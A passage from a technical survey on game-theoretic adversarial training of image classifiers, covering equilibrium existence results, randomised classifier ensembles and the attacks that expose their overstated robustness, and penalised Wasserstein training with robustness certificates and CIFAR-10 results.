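min over f of max over μ̃ of { R(μ̃, f) − C(μ, μ̃) }

Here μ is the distribution of unaltered data, μ̃ is the distribution after the adversary alters it, R is the average loss of classifier f on the altered data, and C is the lowest total cost of moving the inputs from one distribution to the other. The cost of moving a single input can be λ times the L2 distance it moves, so the result covers a norm penalty as well as a hard budget.

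The learner chooses a soft classifier, which gives each label a probability. Under the 0-1 error, this amounts to drawing the label at random with those probabilities. García Trillos and García Trillos proved that the learner's problem has the same value as a problem for the adversary. Their result holds for any loss that is convex in the probabilities and depends only on the probability of the correct label. They also give a formula for an optimal classifier. For a finite dataset, the calculation reduces to a convex problem with finitely many unknowns.

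With the 0-1 error and a penalty of λ per unit of distance, the formula produces label probabilities that change by at most λ per unit of distance. Moving an input by t then raises the chance of an error by at most λt, which is the penalty for the move. The adversary therefore never gains by attacking, and its best payoff equals the error rate on unaltered inputs. In the game with two thresholds, the learner's equilibrium mix already stays within this limit. When λ is 1, it always flags inputs at 1 and flags inputs at 0.6 with probability 0.6, so the probability changes by 0.4 over a distance of 0.4.

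Randomizing the threshold helps the learner in the example with two normal distributions. At λ = 2 and with no hard budget, a fixed threshold at 0 gives the adversary a payoff of 0.229. If the learner instead draws its threshold uniformly between −0.25 and 0.25, the chance of each label changes by 2 per unit of distance within that range, matching λ. The adversary's best payoff falls to 0.161, barely above the fixed threshold's error rate of 0.159 with no adversary. But the adversary gets the same payoff whether or not it attacks the inputs near the threshold. If it attacks them all, the error rate reaches 22.7%, compared with 30.9% for the fixed threshold under attack.

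With cross-entropy, the learner does not need to randomise, because the loss is convex in the probabilities that an ordinary network outputs. The optimal classifier is a softmax, which most classification networks use to produce their probabilities. Pinot and colleagues' theorem applies to a learner that must choose one label per input and is scored on mistakes, so it has little bearing on a learner trained and scored on cross-entropy.

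The 2025 result still lets the learner choose any soft classifier, so it does not show that training a particular network reaches an equilibrium. For a particular network, it gives a lower bound on the adversary's best payoff.

### Convex losses and a squared price

In *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) obtained pure equilibria by changing the adversary's objective. As in Brückner and Scheffer's spam game, the learner's objective includes weight decay and the senders' objective includes a penalty on alterations, but here both players move at the same time.

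At least one pure equilibrium exists under three conditions:

- Both losses are convex and smooth functions of the classifier's score.
- The weight decay and the alteration penalty are smooth and strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount.
- Each player chooses from a closed, bounded and convex set.

Each player's total cost is then bowl-shaped in its own move, so each player has a single best response, which changes gradually with the other player's move. In Pinot and colleagues' game, by contrast, a small shift in the boundary can suddenly make an input worth attacking or relabelling.

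A squared L2 penalty meets the second condition. The plain norm does not, because it has a kink at zero and increases linearly away from it. An equilibrium still exists with the plain norm, since more general fixed-point theorems require only ordinary convexity, but the proof that it is unique no longer works.

As in Brückner and Scheffer's Stackelberg game, the convexity condition excludes zero-sum games unless the losses are linear. The requirement for closed, bounded and convex sets also poorly fits emails described by whether each word is present (1) or absent (0). Brückner and colleagues suggest letting the senders choose values between 0 and 1, but this makes the learner more defensive than it needs to be.

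If a general-sum game has several equilibria and each player aims for a different one, the result can be arbitrarily bad for both. Brückner and colleagues proved that the equilibrium is unique if, in addition, the two losses have the same curvature and the weight decay and alteration penalty are together strong enough. The proof also requires a technical condition on how the players weight individual emails, which equal weights satisfy.

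For example, suppose the learner uses the average logistic loss, the senders use its mirror image, and every email counts equally. Let κ be the learner's weight on ‖w‖² and λ the senders' weight on the average squared perturbation. The equilibrium is unique whenever κλ is at least 1/16, so halving λ doubles the smallest κ that guarantees uniqueness. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the equilibrium may also be unique when κλ is below 1/16.

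The theorem replaces one that Brückner and Scheffer published in 2009, whose proof Kanzow later found to be flawed. The old proof wrote a matrix as the sum of two others, showed that the eigenvalues of each have positive real parts, and assumed that the same must hold for the sum, which is not always true. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 4) and (0, 1) and the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (4, 1) each have 1 as their only eigenvalue, but their sum has eigenvalues 6 and −2.

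### When the learner commits first

A Stackelberg equilibrium exists under much weaker conditions. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) studies people who alter their own data to get a better decision from a classifier and may misjudge gains and losses. It proves that this equilibrium exists if both sides choose from closed and bounded sets and if the people's utility, the classifier's score and the learner's loss are all continuous. The sets and functions don't have to be convex, and the penalty can be a distance such as the L2 norm.

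The result does not cover the 0-1 error, which is not continuous. It also holds only if indifferent people break ties in the learner's favour, for the reason seen in the game with two thresholds.

The table lists the main existence results:

| Source | Loss | Classifiers | Cost or budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinot and colleagues | 0-1 error | Single classifiers, signs of continuous functions | Hard budget plus a price on the L2 norm or on the share of inputs moved | No pure equilibrium if each class is the more likely one somewhere |
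| Pydi and Jog | 0-1 error, two classes | Any decision region | Hard budget | Pure equilibrium |
| Frank and Niles-Weed | Surrogates, two classes | Any function | Hard budget | Pure equilibrium |
| Meunier and colleagues | Bounded losses, including the 0-1 error | Random mixtures from any set | Hard budget | Approximate mixed equilibrium, exact for finite sets |
| García Trillos and García Trillos | Convex in the label probabilities | Any soft classifier | General costs, including a price on the L2 norm | Same value for both players' problems, with a formula for an optimal classifier |
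| Brückner and colleagues | Convex and smooth, separate for each player | Linear | Strongly convex penalty, such as the squared L2 norm | Pure equilibrium, unique under further conditions |
| *Beyond Rational Illusion* | Continuous | Closed and bounded set of weights | Continuous cost, such as a distance | Stackelberg equilibrium |

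## Do randomised classifiers hold up in practice?

The penalised game usually has no pure equilibrium but does have approximate mixed ones, which suggests that the learner should randomise. The simplest way to do this is to train two classifiers and pick one at random for each input. An attack tuned to the first often fails on the second, so the adversary must find a perturbation that fools both, or its attack will work only some of the time.

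### Why a mix can lower the adversary's payoff

Pinot and colleagues start with any classifier, find the adversary's best response to it, and mix in a second classifier that is the learner's best response to that attack. Their Theorem 2 covers the mass penalty, which charges the adversary λ for each input it moves. It states that if the learner plays the first classifier with any probability α between max(λ, 1 − λ) and 1, the adversary's best payoff is strictly lower than against the first classifier alone. They state a similar result for the norm penalty.

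The example with two normal distributions shows the effect for a budget of 0.5 and a mass penalty of λ = 0.5. Against a fixed threshold at 0, the adversary moves 15.0% of the inputs and raises the error rate to 30.9%, for a payoff of 0.309 − 0.5 × 0.150 = 0.234. A second classifier swaps the two labels within 0.5 of the threshold. If the learner uses the fixed threshold with probability 0.7 and the second classifier otherwise, no move raises the chance of an error by more than 0.4. This is less than the penalty, so the adversary moves no inputs. The error rate is then 17.6%, and the adversary's payoff is 0.176.

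Each half of the condition on α limits one kind of harm from the second classifier. The second classifier exposes new inputs just outside the swapped strip, which the adversary can push to where that classifier errs. This push raises the chance of an error by 1 − α, so it is unprofitable if α > 1 − λ. The second classifier also mislabels some inputs that the first gets right, even without an attack. The adversary used to gain 1 − λ from each of those inputs and now gains 1 − α if it leaves them alone, so the learner does better on them if α > λ.

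The guarantee weakens as λ falls. At λ = 0.01, α must exceed 0.99, and the mixes the theorem covers lower the payoff in this example by at most 0.0024. At λ = 0, no α satisfies the condition, so the theorem does not cover an adversary limited only by a hard budget.

### Boosted Adversarial Training

Pinot and colleagues turned the theorem into a training method called Boosted Adversarial Training:

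1. Train a first network with ordinary adversarial training.
2. Perturb the training images with an attack on that network.
3. Train a second network on the perturbed images in the usual way, without attacking it during training.
4. For each new input, draw one of the two networks at random and use its label. A search over weights led to probabilities of 0.8 for the first network and 0.2 for the second.

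On CIFAR-10, the reported accuracies were:

| Training | Unaltered images | Maximum norm 0.031 | L2 norm 0.4 | L2 norm 0.6 | L2 norm 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Boosted | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

These tests used hard limits on perturbation size with no penalty, so the theorem does not cover them. The reported accuracies may also be too high. An adversary could ignore the second network and attack only the first. Even if the second network then labelled every picture correctly, accuracy would be at most 0.8 × 0.42 + 0.2 = 0.536 under the maximum norm, and 0.48 at an L2 norm of 0.8. The figures in the table are higher, so the attack in the test was weaker than this simple one, unless the first network was more robust than the baseline.

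Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, explained why the original test could overstate robustness. The test averaged the two networks' losses and followed the gradient of the average. Suppose two straight decision boundaries at right angles each lie 0.9 from an input, and the perturbation budget is 1. A step of length 1 directly towards either boundary crosses it, but the same step in the average direction gets only 0.71 closer to each and crosses neither. The test then counts the input as safe, even though an attack could fool half of all draws. Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that the averaging attack can miss in this way, and built an attack that takes the individual networks into account.

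They trained new mixes by the same recipe and measured these accuracies:

| Data and limit | Single adversarially trained network | Mix, averaging attack | Mix, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, maximum norm | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 norm 0.5 | 62.4% | 69.2% | 55.4% |
| ImageNet, maximum norm | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |
| ImageNet, L2 norm 0.5 | 47.6% | 49.6% | 42.1% |

The mix did worse than the single network on all five network designs tested on CIFAR-10, under both norms. Varying the mix's weights on CIFAR-10 showed that accuracy under the new attack was highest when the learner always used the first network.

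Running the averaging attack with ten random restarts did not fix the evaluation. Measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose slightly, from 61.1% to 63.0%, although a more thorough attack should lower it. The perturbations found with restarts had a higher average loss, but a higher loss doesn't always mean more errors.

Low transfer of attacks between networks does not guarantee that a mix of them is robust. Dbouk and Shanbhag mixed three networks produced by another method, each about 87% accurate on attacks aimed at the others. The mix was 43.4% accurate under the averaging attack and 14.9% accurate under the new one. An attack on one network may fail on another even though a different perturbation fools both.

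### When randomising can help at all

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, give an exact condition for an adversary with a hard budget. They prove that

risk of the mix = average risk of its members − average matching penny gap

where risk is the error rate under the best attack. The matching penny gap of an input is the probability of drawing a classifier that the adversary could fool there, minus the largest probability of error that it can cause with one perturbation. In the earlier example in which the learner tosses a coin between two classifiers, each has a risk of 100%. The inputs of class B make up half the data and have a gap of ½, so the mix has a risk of 100% − 25% = 75%.

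Mixing beats the best member only if the gap is larger than the difference between the average risk and the best member's risk. In *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) reach the same conclusion for two classifiers and advise making their risks about equal, because a weak second classifier raises the average.

The second network in Boosted Adversarial Training never trains against attacks on itself, and in Pinot and colleagues' tests an ordinary network scored 0.00 under attack. Dbouk and Shanbhag's mixes gave the second network a weight of about 0.1. If it is equally weak, adding it could raise accuracy under attack from the first network's 45.7% to at most 46.5%, even if no perturbation fooled both networks. The measured accuracy was 40.7%, close to the 41.1% (0.9 × 45.7%) expected if the second network contributed nothing.

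With two classes and a hard budget, randomising is never necessary if the learner can use a richer set of classifiers. Any random classifier can be turned into a fixed one by choosing a threshold t and labelling an input A whenever the random classifier would choose A with probability above t. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that the random classifier's risk is at least the average risk of these fixed classifiers over all t, so at least one of them is as good or better. In the coin-toss example, thresholds below ½ give a risk of 100%, and the others label everything B and give 50%. The average is 75%, which equals the mix's risk. For a mix of networks, the fixed classifiers are weighted votes of the same networks.

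This fails with three or more classes. Suppose three inputs, one from each class, form a triangle with sides of 2ε. The adversary can move any two of them to their midpoint, but cannot bring all three together. Any label a fixed classifier gives a midpoint is wrong for at least one of the two inputs that can be moved there, so at least two of the three inputs are vulnerable. A classifier that chooses between the two classes with equal probability at each midpoint has a risk of only ½. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) uses graph theory to study such cases.

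Whether randomising helps also depends on whether perturbation size is capped or penalised. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show that mixing classifiers with parallel boundaries has no benefit under a hard limit, because a perturbation that crosses the farthest reachable boundary also crosses the nearer ones. But in the example with two normal distributions, where size is penalised, drawing the threshold at random helped the learner even though the thresholds are parallel boundaries. The adversary has to accept a larger penalty to cross the farther thresholds, or cross only the nearer ones and succeed less often.

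*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) finds the same deterrent effect when people can change their own data but each change counts against their payoff. In one example, the best fixed classifier has a risk of 0.43, and a random mix of two classifiers has a risk of 0.34. Many people can fool one classifier in the mix without losing too much, but not both.

### Computing the mix

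*Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues, 2016) randomises both players' moves in Brückner and colleagues' game. Each player chooses the parameters of its own probability distribution. The learner then draws its weights from its distribution, and the adversary draws altered data from the other. As in the original game, the adversary incurs a penalty for altering the data.

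An equilibrium exists if the parameter sets are closed, bounded and convex, and each player's expected loss is continuous and is quasiconvex in that player's own parameters. This equilibrium covers only the chosen families of distributions, so a player might still gain by using a distribution outside its family. Rota Bulò and colleagues applied the method to support vector machines for handwritten digits, spam and malware in PDF files. They report that the resulting classifiers had a better trade-off between detection and false alarms than earlier secure classifiers, even against attacks they were not designed for.

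Meunier and colleagues developed methods for neural networks under a hard budget. For a fixed list of classifiers, one algorithm repeatedly finds the best attack on the current mix and shifts weight away from the classifiers this attack fools. A second version rewards the adversary for spreading its probability over many perturbations, which makes the problem smooth enough to solve with gradients and random samples. They also adapted the approach to train the networks themselves. On CIFAR-10, it beat ordinary adversarial training by just over one percentage point but took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four.

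Xie and colleagues use the same kind of reward in FRAT (Fully Randomized Adversarial Training). Each round has three steps:

1. Sample perturbations with PGD plus random noise, so that more damaging ones are more likely.
2. Adjust every network to lower its loss on the perturbed images.
3. Raise the weights of the networks with lower losses and reduce the others.

They tested the methods on CIFAR-10 with two multi-step attacks, one using cross-entropy and the other using gaps between the network's scores:

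| Training | Cross-entropy attack | Score-gap attack | Both attacks combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial | 49.7% | 48.1% | 47.6% |
| Boosted | 53.3% | 45.2% | 45.0% |
| Meunier and colleagues, 4 networks | 50.4% | 47.7% | 47.3% |
| FRAT, 4 networks | 52.1% | 50.1% | 49.4% |

Boosted Adversarial Training looks best under cross-entropy, the loss it trains against, and worst once the score-gap attack is included. This supports Dbouk and Shanbhag's finding, using different attacks. Meunier and colleagues' small advantage also disappears. FRAT still leads ordinary adversarial training by 1.8 points, but each training step takes more than four times as long. That lead may not survive Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, which lowered the boosted mix's score by 20 points and which Xie and colleagues did not use.

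Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, avoid training against the mix altogether. They list existing defences and attacks, measure the accuracy of every defence under every attack, and treat the table as a zero-sum game. Linear programming then finds the probabilities p that maximise a guaranteed accuracy r:

Σ over defences d of p(d) × accuracy(d, a) ≥ r, for every attack a

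Suppose a learner has two defences, and each of two attacks leaves the defence it targets with 20% accuracy and the other with 80%. Choosing between the defences by coin toss guarantees an expected accuracy of 50% against either attack. To include a penalty on perturbation size, one could add λ times each attack's average norm to every accuracy in that attack's column of the payoff table.

On CIFAR-10, the best mix kept at least 63% accuracy under every attack in the table, compared with 45% for the best single defence. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the figures were 24.5% and 11%. Allowing the defences to reject suspicious inputs raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 82.3% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 96.2% to 82.9%.

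The guarantee covers only the listed attacks. In the coin-toss example, adding one attack that leaves both defences at 30% would cut the guarantee from 50% to 30%. Rathbun and colleagues included attacks on several defences at once, but these follow a weighted blend of the defences' gradients. This blending resembles the averaging that made Boosted Adversarial Training look strong, so the 63% could be too high.

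### Recent defences under adaptive attack

An adversary that can query a randomised classifier repeatedly can retry an attack until it succeeds. If an attack works on 30% of draws and the learner redraws each time, at least one of ten attempts will succeed with probability 97%. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues exclude such repeated attempts from their analysis, which measures average error. The adversary can also average many answers to cancel the noise and estimate the underlying classifier more accurately.

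*Random Logit Scaling* (July 2026) tests this second tactic against defences that use noise to hide a network's scores. In its CIFAR-10 tests, an averaging adversary reaches a success rate of almost 80% against one older noise defence and 70% against two others. The paper's own defence, which rescales the scores at random, resists the adversary better, cutting its success rate by at least about 45%.

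Three months later, *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) reported a defence that did better than random scaling against the stronger of two adaptive attacks. The paper's explanation is that averaging removes random variation but not a fixed bias. If that is right, the newer defence does better because it consistently points the adversary in the wrong direction, which doesn't require randomness.

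*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports the highest recent figure, 76.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a randomised network whose adversary has full access to it and the usual maximum-norm budget. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 50.4%. The best earlier randomised defence it lists scored 71.3%. The attack averages over 20 random draws at each step, a standard precaution against noise. But Pinot and colleagues averaged exactly over both of their networks and still overestimated robustness, so this result also needs testing with an attack that does not rely on averaging.

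A proven lower bound on accuracy holds for any attack within the stated perturbation size. *On the Robustness of Randomized Classifiers to Adversarial Examples* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2022) reports such a bound of 45% for a randomised classifier on CIFAR-10 under L2 perturbations of size 0.5. The single adversarially trained network in Dbouk and Shanbhag's tests scored 62.4% at the same size, but a better attack could lower that figure.

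## When does a squared-norm cost make training provably solvable?

Nobody can be sure that an attack on a neural network has found the worst perturbation, so most robustness scores depend on which attack is used in the test. But if the loss is smooth and the penalty on the perturbation's squared L2 norm is large enough, the adversary has exactly one best perturbation, and gradient ascent finds it quickly. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, used this fact to prove that a form of adversarial training converges and to certify how much damage an adversary can do.

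They train on the penalised loss, which is the adversary's best payoff on an input x with label y:

φ(w, x, y) = max over δ of { L(w, x + δ, y) − λ‖δ‖₂² }

The learner minimises the average of φ over the data, so the game is zero-sum.

### Why a high price makes the attack easy

Suppose that moving an input a distance t in some direction raises the loss by gt + (a/2)t², where g is the slope and a is the curvature. After the penalty, the adversary gains

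gt − (λ − a/2)t²

With g = 1 and a = 2, the threshold is λ = 1. At λ = 3 the gain is t − 2t², which has a single peak of 0.125 at t = 0.25. Gradient ascent from t = 0 with a step size of 0.1 closes 40% of the remaining distance to the peak at each step, so after 15 steps t is within 0.05% of 0.25. At λ = 0.5 the gain is t + t²/2, which grows without limit, so the adversary has no best perturbation.

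In a network, the curvature of the loss varies with the input and the direction. Let K be a bound on it, so that the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes by at most K per unit of movement. If λ is above K/2, the payoff curves downwards everywhere by at least 2λ − K. This property is called strong concavity, and it guarantees a single peak. Sinha and colleagues state the condition as λ ≥ K, for penalties with a curvature of at least 1. The squared norm has a curvature of 2, so λ > K/2 is enough. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) uses this form. The earlier condition λ > ‖w‖² for a linear model with squared loss is a special case, with K = 2‖w‖².

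The result does not cover a penalty on the unsquared norm, which adds no curvature in the direction of the perturbation. It also excludes the 0-1 error and networks built from ReLUs, whose output has a kink at zero. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation for a ReLU network is NP-hard, and they recommend smoother units such as ELUs (exponential linear units).

### The algorithm and its convergence rate

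Training repeats three steps:

1. Draw a training input and its label.
2. Starting from the unaltered input, run gradient ascent on the loss minus λ times the squared distance moved. The experiments used 15 steps.
3. Holding the perturbed input fixed, take one gradient step on the weights to lower the loss.

This is close to Mądry and colleagues' training loop, except that a penalty on perturbation size replaces the hard limit. It took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training.

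Above the threshold, the best perturbation is unique and changes smoothly with the weights, so Danskin's theorem applies. If the attack in step 2 is exact, step 3 follows an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the learner's objective. After T updates, the average squared length of that gradient is at most

C/√T + a fixed error from inexact attacks

The proof assumes that the gradients of the loss change at a bounded rate in both the weights and the inputs, that λ is above the threshold, and that the noise from drawing random examples has bounded variance. The 1/√T rate is the same as for ordinary training on a smooth non-convex loss, but C and the fixed error both grow as λ falls toward the threshold.

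When the gradient is zero, the adversary is playing a best response and, to first order, no small change in the weights helps the learner. This is weaker than a Nash equilibrium, because other weights may still give the learner a better classifier. If the loss is also convex in the weights, as in logistic regression, training approaches the learner's best weights.

### A price as a shared budget

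The Wasserstein distance between two datasets is the least work needed to turn the first into the second. Here, the work of moving probability mass is the amount moved times the square of the distance it travels, and labels cannot change. An adversary with a Wasserstein budget ρ can therefore alter the inputs in any way that keeps the average squared movement at or below ρ.

The adversary can use more of this shared budget on the inputs where movement raises the loss most. Suppose the loss rises by 1 per unit of movement on one input and by 3 on another. At λ = 1, the adversary moves them by 0.5 and 1.5, which raises the total loss by 5 with an average squared movement of 1.25. If it had to move both inputs equally far with the same average squared movement, it would move each by 1.12 and raise the total loss by only 4.47.

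For any continuous loss, the price and the budget are related by

worst average loss within budget ρ = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λρ + average of φ }

With a separate budget for each input, the right-hand side was only an upper bound. For the input at distance 1 from the boundary, with a budget of 0.5 and a plain-norm penalty, the bound was 0.5, but the adversary could not cause an error. If the budget instead limits average movement, the adversary can move half of the input's weight the full distance and leave the rest in place. This gives an error rate of 0.5, which equals the bound.

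Sinha and colleagues fix λ in advance, then compute the matching budget as the average squared length of the adversary's perturbations. Starting with a budget is harder because a fixed λ may be far from optimal for that budget, as Bai, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*.

### The robustness certificate

By the same relation, λρ plus the average of φ is an upper bound on the average loss under attack for any penalty coefficient λ. Sinha and colleagues extend this bound from the training data to the population it came from by adding an error term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n training examples. If the loss is bounded, the extended bound holds with high probability for all model weights, values of λ and budgets at once. It is tightest at the budget that matches λ on the training data.

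For example, suppose λ is 0.4, the average of φ on a test set is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The average cross-entropy under attack is then at most 0.09. A misclassified input has a cross-entropy of at least 0.69, because its correct label has a probability of at most one half. The error rate is therefore at most 13%. The same bound holds against an adversary with a hard budget of √0.1, or about 0.32, on each input, because such an adversary cannot exceed the shared budget.

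Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the error term for the whole population may be too large for security applications, and they leave it out of their plots. Applying the certificate to a test set avoids the term but covers only those test inputs. Both certificates require the true value of φ. If gradient ascent stops at a local maximum below the global one, the computed φ is too small and the certificate may be false.

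### What the experiments showed

On MNIST, Sinha and colleagues trained a convolutional network with ELUs, using a penalty weight of about 0.37. The average image has an L2 norm of 9.21, so moving an image by about a ninth of that norm incurs a penalty of 0.37. They compared this network with others trained on one-step and multi-step gradient attacks whose hard L2 limit matched the root-mean-square length of the penalized perturbations.

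All the networks classified at least 99% of unaltered digits correctly. The network trained with the penalty resisted PGD attacks best under both the L2 norm and the maximum norm. However, the adversary's payoff was strongly concave for only 98% of the training images, so the certificate was not fully proven even here.

When the penalty weight on perturbation size was halved to about 0.18, the payoff was non-concave for more than 10% of the images, and most of the difference between the methods disappeared. In a separate comparison, networks trained with hard maximum-norm budgets did better against large perturbations. Sinha and colleagues describe their own method as a heuristic in this range.

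They also trained an agent to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 400 steps while an adversary shifted the simulated state and was penalized for the shift. On the original task, this robust agent and an ordinary one both lasted about 400 steps. The robust agent did much better under physical changes that neither agent had met in training. With a pole twice as heavy, it averaged 334 steps and the ordinary agent 150. With a pole half as long, the averages were 400 and 245, and with gravity five times as strong, they were 399 and 190.

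### What happens at lower prices

K is hard to bound for a deep network. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues note that even computing the steepest slope exactly is NP-hard, and that upper bounds on it reach about a million for AlexNet, an older image classifier. Bounding the curvature is generally at least as hard.

Even if K were only 1,000, λ would have to exceed 500. Where the loss is nearly linear with a slope of 1, the adversary would then move an input by less than 0.001, so the learner would effectively be doing ordinary training. K also depends on the weights, so a λ that is large enough at the start of training may be too small later.

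Useful values of λ therefore tend to lie below the threshold, where the payoff can have several peaks. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues give an example in which the loss forms two hills on a plane, a low one on the right and a high one on the left. With λ = 3, gradient ascent moves the input (−1, 1) to the low hill and the input (1, −1) to the high one. The adversary's payoff for the first input is about 126, but it would be about 415 if the adversary moved that input to the second input's destination.

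In a best response, swapping the destinations of two inputs with the same label also cannot reduce the total squared movement. Otherwise, the adversary could cause the same loss for a smaller penalty. Gradient ascent on each input separately can violate this condition, and Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues propose two remedies. One pauses the ascent at intervals and moves each input to another input's destination if that raises the payoff. The other trains a network to output the perturbed inputs as the gradient of a convex function, which guarantees that no such swap reduces the total squared movement.

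The reassignment method provably comes arbitrarily close to a best response for any positive penalty on perturbation size, with probability approaching 1 as the batch grows. The proof assumes that inputs can occur anywhere in the input space. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values each, the batch would probably have to be impractically large.

Their comparison includes a method from Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Gradient Flow Sampler-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, which draws random samples from a worst-case distribution and also allows non-convex losses. On CIFAR-10, with an L2 limit of 0.5 for the test attacks, the results were:

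| Training | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 0.2% | – |
| Hard budget | 90.1% | 50.3% | 659 s |
| Price, separate gradient ascent | 90.1% | 48.9% | 1,320 s |
| Price, random sampling | 91.0% | 50.4% | 6,396 s |
| Price, with reassignment | 91.4% | 54.5% | 3,612 s |
| Price, gradient of a convex function | 91.4% | 57.7% | 4,037 s |

Both remedies improve on separate gradient ascent, but that baseline is low. Rony and colleagues' 2018 network scored 67.6% at the same L2 limit, though against different attacks. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues were not aiming for a record score, and they suggest combining their methods with other training techniques.

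It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from avoiding wasted movement. The two new methods waste the least movement, but random sampling wastes the most and still beats separate gradient ascent.

### Shared budgets and certificates without a high price

Bai and colleagues train against a perturbation budget shared across images, rather than a fixed penalty on perturbation size. For small budgets, the best attack moves each image by a distance approximately proportional to the size of its loss gradient. This approximation requires a limit on the slope of the loss but not on its curvature. It provides no certificate, because the worst-case loss can exceed the approximation.

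They measured each image's perturbation by the maximum norm and set the budget at 8 on the 0–255 colour scale. One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 57.1% accurate when each image had its own budget and 43.0% accurate when the images shared a budget. After up to 20 more passes through the data with the new method, these figures rose to 60.0% and 50.5%.

Accuracy under the shared budget rose by 1.2 to 9.7 points across five networks. The three networks that had originally trained on extra data lost 1.4 to 3.1 points under separate budgets. All these scores come from 20-step gradient attacks, so stronger attacks could lower them.

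Training against a shared budget can still overfit. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy on attacked test images starts to fall partway through such training, as it does in standard adversarial training. Because the training set is only a sample, their remedy also lets the adversary change how likely different examples are, within a limit.

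With high probability, the test loss under attack is provably no higher than the worst-case training loss with a slightly larger budget. The proof needs no limit on curvature, but it does need far more training examples than the number of small balls required to cover the space of images, unless the adversary can change the probabilities a great deal. Liu and colleagues argue that this number is manageable because CIFAR-10 images vary in only about 26 dimensions. But even two balls per dimension would make 67 million, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

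*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) gives a certificate that works for losses with kinks and jumps. For each distance t, Chu computes the largest rise in loss that moving any one training input by up to t can cause, then takes the lowest concave curve on or above these values. If the budget limits average movement, the height of the curve at that budget bounds the rise in average loss.

For the input at distance 1 from the boundary, the 0-1 error stays the same under perturbations smaller than 1 and increases by 1 under perturbations of size 1 or more. The lowest concave curve on or above these increases climbs in a straight line from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At a budget of 0.5, its height is 0.5, which equals the worst case found earlier. An older kind of certificate multiplies the budget by the steepest slope of the loss, which gives no finite bound here because the error jumps. For deep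 networks, the increases are hard to compute exactly, so Chu uses a looser score that can be computed layer by layer.

### A squared term that sets the step size

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization*, use a squared norm to speed up training. They replace the loss with a straight-line approximation around a starting perturbation z. With g for the gradient of the loss there, the adversary maximises

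g·(δ − z) − (λ/2)‖δ − z‖₂²

within a hard maximum-norm budget. The approximation has no curvature, so any positive λ makes this payoff strongly concave. The best perturbation is z + g/λ, with each pixel's change cut back to the allowed range.

The squared term measures distance from z, not from the unaltered image, so it sets the length of the attack step, which is 1/λ times the gradient. Only the hard budget limits the total perturbation.

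The formula also shows how the perturbation depends on the weights. Zhang and colleagues use this dependence to add a correction to the learner's update, so that the learner anticipates the adversary's response as a Stackelberg leader would. The correction matters here because the adversary maximises an approximation of the learner's loss instead of the loss itself. Zhang and colleagues attribute the need for it to the hard budget, but under Danskin's theorem, a fixed budget alone does not create that need.

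Training provably converges towards a stationary point at a rate of 1/√T, under assumptions about the bias of gradients computed on small batches. The result applies to the approximate game, so it does not show that the attack finds the worst perturbation for the real loss.

On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues compared their method with seven-step PGD training and two faster methods based on a single gradient-sign step. One of the faster methods adds a term that keeps gradients at nearby inputs aligned. Each network faced AutoAttack with the same maximum-norm budget that it trained against:

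| Training | Time | Unaltered, budget 8 | AutoAttack, budget 8 | Unaltered, budget 16 | AutoAttack, budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sign step | 7.7 min | 82.4% | 41.9% | 44.2% | 12.5% |
| One sign step, aligned gradients | 25.1 min | 79.7% | 43.2% | 58.3% | 18.0% |
| Fast bi-level | 20.5 min | 80.0% | 45.2% | 68.2% | 18.8% |
| Seven-step PGD | 121.5 min | 81.4% | 47.1% | 61.6% | 23.0% |

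The fast bi-level method took about a sixth as long as PGD training. Its accuracy under attack was within two points of PGD training's at the smaller perturbation budget and about four points lower at the larger one.

The value of λ still needed tuning. At the larger budget, cutting λ to a fifth of its highest tested value raised accuracy under a PGD attack from 19.0% to 27.7%, but a further cut lowered accuracy to 25.3%.

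## Does alternating attack and retraining converge?

"Convergence" in training can mean that the players' moves stop changing, that the learner's loss levels off, or that play reaches an equilibrium. The loss can level off while the moves keep changing, and both can settle without play reaching an equilibrium.

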